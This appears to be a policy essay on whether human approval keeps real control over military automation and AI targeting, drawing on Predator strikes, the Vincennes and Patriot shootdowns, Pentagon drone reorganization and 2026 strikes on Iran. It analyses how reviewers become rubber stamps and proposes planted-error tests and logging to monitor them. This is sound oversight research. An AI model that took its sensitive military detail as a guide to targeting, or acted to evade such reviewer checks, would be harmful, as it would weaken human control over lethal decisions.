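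Live video changed supervision more than automatic landing did. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator followed vehicles thought to be carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* (Chris Woods, 2015) describes how many people were involved in what followed. An Air Force crew flew the drone from the grounds of CIA headquarters in Virginia. General Tommy Franks, watching from Florida with a legal adviser, held off striking the building the men had entered. The crew fired at a vehicle outside, and Omar escaped. In Saudi Arabia, the Air Force generals who were supposed to be running the air war saw the explosion on their screens and did not know who had ordered it.

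A lawyer thousands of miles away could advise on a single missile that night, which had rarely been possible before. Later in the war, this kind of legal review became routine for planned strikes. Senior officers could also take decisions away from the people below them. In *Tactical Generals* (2009), P. W. Singer describes a four-star general who watched a compound on Predator video for two hours and then picked the size of the bomb himself. By the definitions used here, control had moved upwards, but it improved only if the general knew something about the compound that the officers on the spot did not.

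The CIA carried out its first drone strike outside a declared war zone in November 2002, in Yemen, and began a long campaign in Pakistan in 2004. Because these strikes were covert actions, the intelligence committees in Congress oversaw them, while the armed services committees oversaw the military's strikes. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, wrote in 2012 that its staff had held 28 monthly meetings to review the CIA's strikes. That is closer scrutiny than many military operations receive. But the reviewers could not publish their findings, and for years the government would not acknowledge the campaign, so outsiders could not check the reviewers' conclusions.

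The CIA and the military were less separate than the law suggests. Former drone operators said in the 2014 documentary *Drone* that a regular Air Force squadron had flown the CIA's missions over Pakistan. If so, a uniformed crew flew the drones, a civilian agency chose the targets, and a committee that did not oversee the Air Force checked the results.

### The Uruzgan strike

Early on 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada began following three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, not far from a US special forces team. The vehicles carried about thirty people, including women and children. Analysts in Florida were watching the same video to tell the crew what it showed. David Cloud's *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reconstructs the next few hours from transcripts.

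The analysts typed messages to the crew, and more than once they mentioned children. The crew was sceptical. As the report was passed along, the children were described as adolescents, who could be fighters. The special forces captain had no video and relied on the radio, where he heard mostly the crew's version. After nearly four hours the vehicles had turned away from his men and were about seven miles off, but he still believed they were a threat and approved an attack. Army helicopters fired the missiles. American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while Afghan elders counted 23, two of them small boys.

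Major General Timothy McHale of the Army led the main inquiry. He criticized the Predator crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting. He also found that command posts with access to better information had failed to analyse it and warn the captain. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

A simple calculation shows why so many watchers gave so little protection. Suppose that each of three people misses a given mistake one time in five. If each examines the evidence separately, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1%. If the second and third people see only the first person's summary, they can hardly catch a mistake in it, so the chance that all three miss it stays near one in five. The captain in Uruzgan was in the third person's position. An AI agent that condenses video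 into a few lines for a commander would have the role that the Predator crew had that morning.

The analysts in Florida had the best idea of what was in the vehicles but could not stop the attack, and the captain who could have stopped it did not know about the children. McHale's inquiry is some evidence that rivalry protects control, since an Army general had no obvious reason to spare an Air Force crew, and he also criticized headquarters on the ground. But the inquiry began after the deaths, and nobody from a competing organization had been checking the crew's descriptions while the vehicles were still on the road.

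### Replicator and the overlapping offices

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She ran it from the top of the Pentagon, partly to avoid the services' slow purchasing. Steckler notes that it had delivered hundreds by its deadline. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that some of the chosen drones were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to build, and that the Pentagon was having trouble finding software to control different makers' drones together. Running the program from the top of the Pentagon had not solved those problems.

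Its successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, began within Special Operations Command. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) explains that the Pentagon chose that command because it could move quickly and had flexible powers to buy equipment. The group had received about $226 million, and for fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for about $54 billion, around 240 times as much.

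Other drone offices were multiplying. At a conference in April 2026, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, listed several that overlapped, including two in his own service. He said the Navy and the Marine Corps should not be building "two versions of the same autonomous future". General Eric Smith, the Marine commandant, agreed, citing cost. That month Southern Command, which runs US operations in Latin America, was setting up its own autonomous warfare command. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the new command would use air, surface and underwater drones against drug traffickers.

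Smith also said that Marines should not need permission to use small drones, just as they don't need it to throw a hand grenade, according to DefenseScoop's *Military leaders want a more integrated, joint approach to drone dominance*. This would keep a person in control, but a very junior one with no general or lawyer watching, which is nearly the reverse of what happened on the first night in Afghanistan. The comparison works for a drone that flies a few hundred metres to a target the Marine can see, but it is less reassuring for one that keeps searching after it has lost its link.

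Hegseth responded to the overlap by creating a portfolio manager for unmanned systems in a memo of 29 June. According to *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026), the office covers small drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots and counter-drone weapons, along with the AI and swarming software that guides them. It decides whether a system moves to the next stage of development, can have money shifted between the services' programmes, and can stop any system from reaching the field. The Pentagon's release, reprinted in Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), gives the office direction over all unmanned activities and their funding. But the memo itself leaves the largest programmes with the services, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft,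 a drone meant to fly alongside fighters, and the Navy's refuelling drone.

The power to halt a system is a real check, and a single official who holds it is easier to blame than a committee. But another provision weakens oversight by requiring every part of the department to clear its drone plans with the office before contacting members of Congress. Services have often used such contacts to defend their own projects and disparage a competitor's, and some of what they said was true. If the Army knows that the office's favourite drone fails in heavy jamming, it may now need the office's consent to tell Congress this when discussing its own plans.

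The Pentagon's independent testers are poorly placed to fill that gap. Scanlon reports a GAO finding that, after the cuts of 2025, the testing office was monitoring only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one of the fast routes for buying weapons.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth went further on 30 September, when he said he wanted Autonomous Warfare Command to be a full combatant command, of which the United States has eleven. In April he had spoken of a "sub-unified" command, which would have worked under an existing headquarters as US Forces Korea does. The services recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands use them. Vincent reports that the new command would have "service-like authorities", so it would also do some of the services' work. Hegseth said he meant to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", letting troops and engineers change a drone together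 as they learned from using it.

Two men lead Project Agincourt, the team that will prepare the command: Owen West, a former Marine who had been running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. They also direct the portfolio manager's office, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026). They therefore control most drone purchases while designing the organization that will take over the drones.

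The Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command the day after Hegseth spoke. His memo also called for a separate Army executive to buy autonomous systems and for drone specialists in every unit that could use them (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*). The Navy had opened a development center for robotic systems the week before. Two weeks later, Hegseth said that each service would create a component command, which is how a service usually supplies forces to a combatant commander (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

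By December 2026 the arrangement looked like this.

| Body | Status | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Working since July | Buying most drones and their software |
| Project Agincourt | Working since 30 September | Planning the joint command |
| Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare | Working by October | Continuing Replicator's line of work |
| Task Force Easy | Working by October | Improving small attack drones and ground robots |
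| Southern Command's autonomous warfare command | Launched in April | Using drones against traffickers |
| Navy development center | Opened on 24 September | Tactics, training and testing at sea |
| Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command | Ordered on 1 October | Leading the Army's shift to autonomous systems |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Due by 1 October 2027 | Leading autonomous warfare for all the services |

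The joint task force is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under a new name, according to Colonel Michael Penn, who commands Task Force Easy (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy to enable drone tech*). Penn complained that US forces adapt new technology more slowly than their enemies. His team, which began under the old group, also trains troops and writes standards. This work overlaps with what the Navy center does for sailors and what the new command will presumably do for everyone.

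According to the November planning memo, West and Strasiser want to consult Congress about the command's special powers by 31 December and send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The mission statement that Vincent quotes from the memo is about building cheap drones quickly, adapting them and sustaining "persistent combat power". It doesn't mention testing or human judgment, though the memo is only one page long.

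The schedule may slip. A new combatant command needs legislation, and Myers reported in October that its start-up money depended on a budget bill that might not pass (*Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, 2026). Cancian, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expects all of Hegseth's recent initiatives to take a long time (*Reshaping Defense*, 2026).

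### Whether one command would remove a check

Rivalry between the services has a poor reputation among the people who fund it. In March 1948 James Forrestal, the first defense secretary, gathered the service chiefs at Key West, Florida, to settle "who will do what with what". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the quarrels continued, wasted time and money, and created new dangers in command and control. The confusion on the first night in Afghanistan was an example of such danger. A single drone command might have prevented it, because one officer would have known who was flying the Predator and who could order it to fire.

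The strongest argument for a single command is therefore that it would make responsibility easier to trace. After a wrongful strike, an investigator could ask one organization who had bought the drone, trained the crew and written the rules for using it. Hegseth's merger of buying and fighting could also get failures fixed sooner, because a commander who has to fight with a bad drone has a strong reason to fix it.

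That incentive weakens when the victims are not the user's own troops. If a drone regularly mistook farm lorries for rocket launchers, the command would have to report a defect in a drone it had bought itself. A user separate from the buyer at least has no stake in protecting the buyer's reputation.

The drone record suggests that merging the services' drone programmes would bring a real but limited loss. Competition between the Army and the Air Force produced two ways of flying the same aircraft, and the safer way of landing eventually spread. Competition did much less to reveal mistaken strikes, which came to light mainly through journalists, local people and formal inquiries. Rival services seldom had both the evidence and a reason to use it. The Pentagon would therefore lose some ability to compare technical approaches, but not a strong check on the choice of targets, since rivalry had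 not provided one.

The rules around the command matter more. Special Operations Command is the obvious model. Congress created it in a 1986 law and gave it a budget and the power to buy equipment, much as Hegseth wants for drones. Thirty years later, legislators concluded that it needed closer civilian supervision, and they gave an assistant secretary of defense more authority over it, somewhat like a service secretary's authority over a service. Nobody has publicly proposed such an overseer for the drone command, and Hegseth could still fall back on delegated powers to start it. The command could then buy and use weapons before anyone had decided who should supervise both activities together.

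The services also keep some means of disagreeing. The Navy's new center will test drones in realistic conditions, including with communications jammed. In an order quoted in *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia* (Harper, 2026), Caudle wrote that systems that fail would be "improved, redirected, or stopped". The Pentagon could have a single owner for each drone and still get a second opinion if the center can publish its results within the department and the joint command has to respond to them. That second opinion will disappear, while the duplicate offices remain, if the component commands merely pass on the joint command's equipment and doctrine.

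### What 2027 could settle

The legislation should show whether the new command will carry out attacks itself or supply drones and crews to the regional commanders. If it supplies them, commanders in the Pacific or the Middle East would remain outside the new command and could reject what they received. If the law also named a civilian overseer and protected the services' right to talk to Congress, it would answer much of the objection to a single command.

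A disagreement over a drone would show better than an organization chart whether the services can still check the portfolio manager's office. Sooner or later the Navy center, or a unit in Southern Command, will test a drone that the manager has approved and find that it picks the wrong targets. The services' check will have survived consolidation if the office then holds the drone back, but not if it fields the drone unchanged and the testers' report goes no further.

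The June memo has also unintentionally made a comparison possible. One office now oversees small drones, while the services still run the biggest programmes. By late 2027 auditors could count, for each group, how many systems independent testers had examined, how many serious faults they had found before fielding and how many deliveries had stopped as a result. The groups differ in price and complexity, so a small gap would prove little. But if testers were finding targeting errors in the services' large drones and almost none in thousands of cheaper ones, the most likely explanation would be that nobody had checked the cheaper drones for such errors.

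## Whether human approval remains a real decision: air defence and targeting software

Rivalry between the services did little to expose mistaken strikes, so much depends on the person who approves each attack. Bode warns that this person can be present at the end of the process without affecting its result. Air defence is a good test of this warning because crews have worked with automated systems for decades and investigators have examined their worst errors in detail. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner after misreading data that were mostly correct. In 2003 American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their equipment had misclassified.

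### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship had followed them into Iranian territorial waters, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). Iran Air Flight 655 then took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the Iranian air force, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The airliner left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable in the ship's operations room.

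The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's air defence system. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry.

| Minutes after take-off | What the crew did | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away with a civilian code |
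| 3 | The identification supervisor saw a military code and announced a possible F-14 | Only the civilian code, at about 6,200 feet |
| 4 | The ship reported that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; one officer called out that it might be an airliner | A climb through 7,000 feet |
| 5 | Captain Will Rogers held his fire at 20 miles | A climb through 10,000 feet |
| 6 | An operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and Rogers decided to fire | A climb from about 11,000 to 12,000 feet |
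| 7 | The ship launched two missiles | A climb to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit |

All 290 people on board died.

The false military code may have come from a military plane on the ground. The identification supervisor used a device that queries aircraft within a chosen area and displays their replies. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the area being queried did not move with the aircraft. Atmospheric conditions that morning could have carried the military plane's reply to the ship. Other people in the room heard "F-14", and an operator put that label on the large display.

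The altitude error is harder to explain. The large displays showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but its altitude appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles. The operator who reported that the aircraft was descending had a readout that would have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts evidence to fit what he expects. Fogarty also thought the operator might have called out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and that others mistook the numbers for altitude.

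Rogers relied on his air-warfare officer, who passed on a report that the aircraft was descending without checking the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," the officer said of the men who had reported it. The task force commander in Bahrain had also agreed to the engagement, but he could not check the identification because he had no live data link. As in the Uruzgan strike, several people endorsed a claim without examining the evidence for themselves.

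The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reached a different conclusion. Two men aboard recalled identifying the aircraft as an airliner and reporting it, though the officer they said they told did not remember this. The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it was giving off no fighter radar signals and would not pass close to his ship. He was not fighting gunboats at the time, as the Vincennes was. One of the Vincennes's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell from the desks.

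Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because the gunboats occupied him for much of the rest.

The senior officers disagreed about whether correct information would have changed the outcome. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis, and Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that correct information would have changed the decision, because an attacker could have used a civilian code and air corridor and still attacked from the airliner's true altitude. He thought Rogers was entitled to treat the aircraft as part of the attack until someone proved otherwise.

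Crowe's argument shows how much the first label mattered. Once the crew had assumed the aircraft was hostile, they needed evidence to clear it, and they treated its silence as a further sign of danger. But an airliner might well have been silent too, because its pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency, and Fogarty found that the ship's warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

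The crew had trained against missiles, small boats and terrorist aircraft. But the ship left for the Gulf five days after receiving its orders and missed two of the usual exercises for the region. Fogarty recommended exercises with drones flying like airliners, an option to show altitude on the large displays, and a way to make the query area follow a selected aircraft. He also wanted to free the air-warfare officer from radio-talker duties. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the recommendations, with his senior officers' changes, and withdrew the only censure, a private letter to the air-warfare officer.

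### A Tornado classified as a missile

Fifteen years later, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq while a US Army Patriot battery watched for ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) recounts that the battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight towards the battery. The aircraft did not answer an electronic query. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

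According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers display their classifications as icons, so a wrong one looks much like a correct one. In this case, the classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the Army should have based the rules on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

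The crew had little other information. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without a cockpit warning, and the battery had not loaded the codes it needed to send a simpler query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that automation depends on the organization around it, and much of that organization was missing here.

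The board said Patriot crews had learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognize false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, the crew could have been killed while they waited.

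A second Patriot shootdown killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, found that the Patriot system had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, but the US Army reported no deaths or injuries.

The Board also explains why trusting the software was riskier in Iraq than it would have been in the war it was designed for. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. If, for illustration, the software had recognized every real missile but mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms and nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five. If the enemy had fired as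 many missiles as the coalition flew sorties, the same software would have been right almost every time. Patriot's actual error rate was evidently much lower than one in 1,000, but the trust that made sense in a heavy missile attack was still misplaced when there were many friendly aircraft and few missiles.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft in eleven engagements. According to an earlier Army briefing, part of the problem was that Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)).

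The United States and Britain explained the Tornado's loss differently. US officials said a transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft (American Forces Press Service, 2004). Investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's rules, equipment or training. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, but the British list is more useful for judging human control because it identifies decisions the Army could change before another transponder failed.

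By December 2004 the Army said it had improved Patriot through changes to hardware, software and tactics. The Defense Science Board still wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. In 2005 the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, called for simulations with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A test without friendly aircraft can't show whether a crew that fires quickly enough also knows when to hold fire.

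### How the Navy and the Army organized approval

Aegis and Patriot offer similar levels of automation. In both, people can identify aircraft themselves or let the software do it, and in the most automated mode the system fires unless someone stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, compares how the US Navy used these options with Aegis and how the US Army used them with Patriot.

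| | Navy with Aegis | Army with Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| General preference | Decisions by people | Decisions by the system |
| Official guidance | Places responsibility on the crew | Made automatic engagement the default in 2002 |
| Identification | Several qualified sailors, who can work by hand even in an automatic mode | Heavy reliance on the software's classification |
| Training | Warns that identification equipment may fail | Rote drills, with less practice in judgment |
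| Fatal error | The crew believed reports that the system's data contradicted | Crews accepted classifications that were wrong |

This is probably the best public evidence that an organization can shape human control as much as a machine does. The Navy and the Army had similar modes to choose from but gave people different jobs. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The rules allowed that person to refuse, but training encouraged them to agree. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for CNAS (2017) that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

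But the comparison has weaknesses. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it may partly reflect lessons from that incident. Under the same manual, crews are to assume a contact is an enemy if they are short of time and cannot get a correct electronic reply. Doubting the equipment would not have protected an airliner under that rule. The two services also faced different threats, and a few accidents cannot show which approach was safer overall.

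Kahn and colleagues go further than the official record when they also say that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. Aegis correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, but Crowe noted that it could not identify an aircraft's type. A reading from the ship's own equipment had prompted the F-14 report, so the crew did not simply ignore the machine. They believed that reading, which fitted their fears, and overlooked the readings that didn't fit.

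### Experiments on automation bias

We can't tell from accidents how often people accept bad advice, because investigators rarely study approvals that turned out well. Experiments can measure this, though participants are under much less pressure. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), whose research Kahn and colleagues draw on, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task like the one later used with West Point cadets.

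People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and the source of the advice. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short demonstration of the brigade's agent could make the fires officer trust it more without making him better at finding its mistakes.

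That condition is still very uncertain. Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign people's knowledge of AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. They also chose a scenario in which they saw no reason to expect real decision-makers' attitudes to differ much from the public's. The West Point results cast some doubt on this, because the cadets were less swayed by advice than the public. But changing their answers less often does not show that the cadets spotted more errors, since people who ignore good advice also keep their first answer.

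Trained professionals can still be misled by faulty AI advice. In experiments with clinicians, accurate AI advice improved diagnostic accuracy modestly, while biased advice reduced it by about three times as much. Even when the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy was 9.1 percentage points below the clinicians' unaided level. A written rationale may therefore do little to help an officer reviewing targets, unless it points to something she can check herself.

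*AI nuclear integration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two experiments on automation bias in a nuclear setting, the second of which used language models in place of human participants. This makes large trials cheap, but it can't show how a tired officer would respond to a language model's advice. A better test would give officers a full shift of nominations with known errors hidden among them, and compare their decisions with and without the model's advice.

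### Twenty reviewers and a thousand targets

Targeting staffs usually have more time than air defence crews, but they may have to make far more decisions. At the September 2026 hearing that Oliverio covered, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. A simple calculation shows how much the effect of human approval depends on the number of decisions and how well people check them.

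Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day and 95 per cent of them are correct. Twenty reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift with no breaks or other duties, can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each target. Of the 50 wrong nominations, they would let ten through if they caught 80 per cent of the errors and 40 if they caught 20 per cent.

| Targets a day | Minutes for each | Wrong nominations | Errors approved at an 80% catch rate | Errors approved at a 20% catch rate |
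|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 500 | 100 | 400 |

Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors as they get less time for each target. If that share fell from 80 to 20 per cent while volume rose tenfold, wrong approvals would rise from ten to 400 a day. The service could keep 14.4 minutes for each target by hiring 180 more reviewers. It could instead improve the software, but if reviewers caught only 20 per cent of errors, keeping wrong approvals at ten a day would require that no more than one nomination in 800 be wrong.

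Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to check evidence that might contradict the nomination. Fourteen minutes spent rereading the software's own summary may be less useful than two minutes with the original video. The air-warfare officer on the Vincennes could have found the airliner's true altitude with a glance. The Patriot crew was cut off from the wider air picture and might have gained little from looking at the same symbol for another minute, although the classification would probably have changed in that time.

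### When approval is a decision

Approval is most likely to be a real decision when the reviewer can see evidence independent of the software's conclusion, has time to check it, and has practised recognizing false alarms. Refusing also has to be normal and acceptable. This is easier to achieve for a planned strike on a bridge than for a missile that may hit the reviewer's own unit. For planned strikes, the service can require evidence for attacking rather than for holding back. An unanswered question then delays the strike, whereas on the Vincennes it helped to justify firing.

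These conditions may be impossible to meet in missile defence, even if a person has to press a button to fire. The people who set the system up then make much of the decision. In the Tornado case, someone chose the characteristics of missiles worldwide over those of Iraqi missiles, and other people planned the aircraft's route without taking full account of the Patriot batteries. This only partly supports the view that control moves to others, because none of them could see the particular aircraft or stop the missile. A service that accepts automatic fire can still exercise control by narrowing the classification rules, setting aside safe routes for its own aircraft and limiting when crews may use the automatic mode.

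Records could show whether approval is working, but a list of signatures would not be enough. The refusal rate can also mislead, because a team that exercises judgment can have the same rate as one that does not. In the example with 1,000 targets, a careful team that rejects 40 nominations might catch 40 of the 50 errors. A team that rejects 40 at random would have the same refusal rate of 4 per cent but catch only about two errors.

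Planted errors would distinguish the two teams if there were enough of them. If reviewers caught eight out of ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 50 to well over 90 per cent. If they caught 40 out of 50, the range would narrow to roughly 67 to 90 per cent. The service would need to repeat the test on busy days and late in shifts, and use errors that resemble the software's actual mistakes. It would also have to remove the planted targets before anyone could attack them.

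For real nominations, the software should log how long each one stayed open, which original images or reports the reviewer looked at, and why the reviewer approved or refused it. Later investigations of strikes could then show which errors the reviewers had missed. The logs would reveal a reviewer who approved hundreds of targets without opening any of the evidence, but they would not prove that anyone had thought carefully, since a person can open a video without watching it.

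The tapes from the Vincennes recorded, second by second, which aircraft many of the operators had selected. But investigators could not extract the data from the display system that Rogers and his air-warfare officer used, so they could not tell from the tapes what either man had called up on his console before the ship fired.

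## Whether written limits hold in war: submarines in 1941 and Iran in 2026

A service could give its reviewers time and independent evidence in peacetime, then take both away in the first week of a war. Most American rules on human approval are department policy, which officials can change much faster than a law. In 1941 the US Navy dropped a stronger limit, a treaty rule against sinking merchant ships without warning, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 is a more recent test of written limits, though the Pentagon has withheld much of the evidence.

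### The order of 7 December 1941

Under the traditional rules, a warship had to stop a merchant ship, search it and get the crew to safety before sinking it. Unrestricted submarine warfare means skipping these steps and firing without warning. The United States entered the First World War in 1917 largely because Germany did this. Afterwards, the United States supported treaties that held submarines to the older rules. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 bound American captains to these rules, and the Navy repeated them in its own instructions.

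Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, reversed this policy about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, he ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan, according to HistoryNet's review of Holwitt's *Execute Against Japan* (2009). The book traces the order to years of preparation by naval officers, although the timing makes it look like revenge.

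Those officers had planned for thirty years to blockade Japan. Stark's Plan Dog, which became the national strategy, depended on wearing down an economy that relied on imports. The Naval War College and experienced submariners argued for unrestricted warfare in an internal debate months before the attack, as Doughty (2016) recounts. They also objected that the treaties had not outlawed guns on merchant ships. An armed freighter could sink a submarine that surfaced to search it, so under Navy doctrine, captains were not to surface and search a ship sailing alone.

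Holwitt concludes that naval officers made the decision almost entirely outside the civilian chain of command, and that it contradicted what the president and the State Department had repeatedly said in public. He finds this troubling, though he believes the campaign was necessary. Posen's theory that civilians push reluctant officers to change fits the episode badly.

Stark could change the rules in an evening, but the submarine force took much longer to adapt. Captains had trained for what one of them, Dick Voge, called "an orthodox, an ethical war". The Navy relieved some of them for lack of aggression, and younger officers worked out new tactics in combat. The submarines' torpedoes were also faulty. The Bureau of Ordnance had never tested its secret magnetic detonator on a live warhead, and it blamed the crews' aim when torpedoes ran too deep or exploded early. Submariners had to run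 their own trials and had no reliable torpedoes until October 1943. American submarines sank 180 ships in 1942 and 603 in 1944. By the end of the war, the blockade had caused widespread hunger in Japan and among its troops overseas.

The Navy never replaced the rule it had dropped. When it reissued its instructions in April 1944, it still told submariners that Article 22 applied. Slade Cutter, a captain disgusted by sinking fishing boats, asked Admiral Charles Lockwood what to do about them. Lockwood replied, "let your conscience be your guide". Cutter left the boats alone after that, but other captains kept sinking them.

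In January 1943 Dudley Morton, perhaps the force's most influential captain, had already gone much further by ordering his crew to fire on survivors of a sunken transport. He reasoned that any soldier who reached the shore might kill an American, and nobody censured him. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war. Of the 1,126 people aboard, 282 died from all causes, including the torpedo attack and drowning.

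### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Navy's war plans were a better guide to its conduct than its published rules, which would have misled a forecaster in both 1941 and 1944. For AI, the equivalent would be the approval times that staffs assume in their plans and practise in exercises. The submarine campaign also somewhat supports the view that control moves to other people. Once the Navy had lifted one limit without setting another, individual captains decided whether to spare a fishing boat or men in the water.

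But although Stark's order permitted more targets, a captain still chose among them and could let a ship go, as Cutter did. An order that let drones attack without approval would remove that opportunity to refuse.

The military pressure was also unusual. A submarine that surfaced to search a ship gave up concealment, its main protection. Holwitt thinks the United States would have adopted unrestricted warfare sooner or later because defeating Japan required it. It is hard to make a similar case for removing people from planned strikes. The 1941 case is also a single, famous failure, so it can't show how often written limits fail.

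### The pace of the strikes on Iran

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, described this as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. His command confirmed it was using a range of AI tools to manage large amounts of data.

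Public accounts differ on how much the software contributed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This goes further than the command's own statement, which was about managing data. The figure of 1,000 is also given for the targets that US forces hit, so it is easy to confuse those with the targets that software proposed.

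Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who has written about military lawyers, told Fortune (2026) that conducting the strikes in that way would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. Cooper's comparison casts some doubt on this. If Epic Fury was nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault, planners in 2003 reached more than half of Epic Fury's scale without language models, although they needed far more people. A planned war can also begin with a target list that staffs have spent years building. Forces hit one target every 86 seconds on average, but reviewers may have checked many of the targets long before the strikes began.

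RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that misunderstandings about AI in these strikes have obscured deeper questions about how far armed forces are trading deliberation for speed. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that more than 179 data feeds now go into Maven and that the speed of the process is eroding people's ability to cross-check it. This is a reporter's account, and the Pentagon has published no error rates that would confirm or refute it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has committed itself further to Maven. In a March memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg called for making it a "program of record", which would give it stable funding, and every combatant command was already using it (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026).

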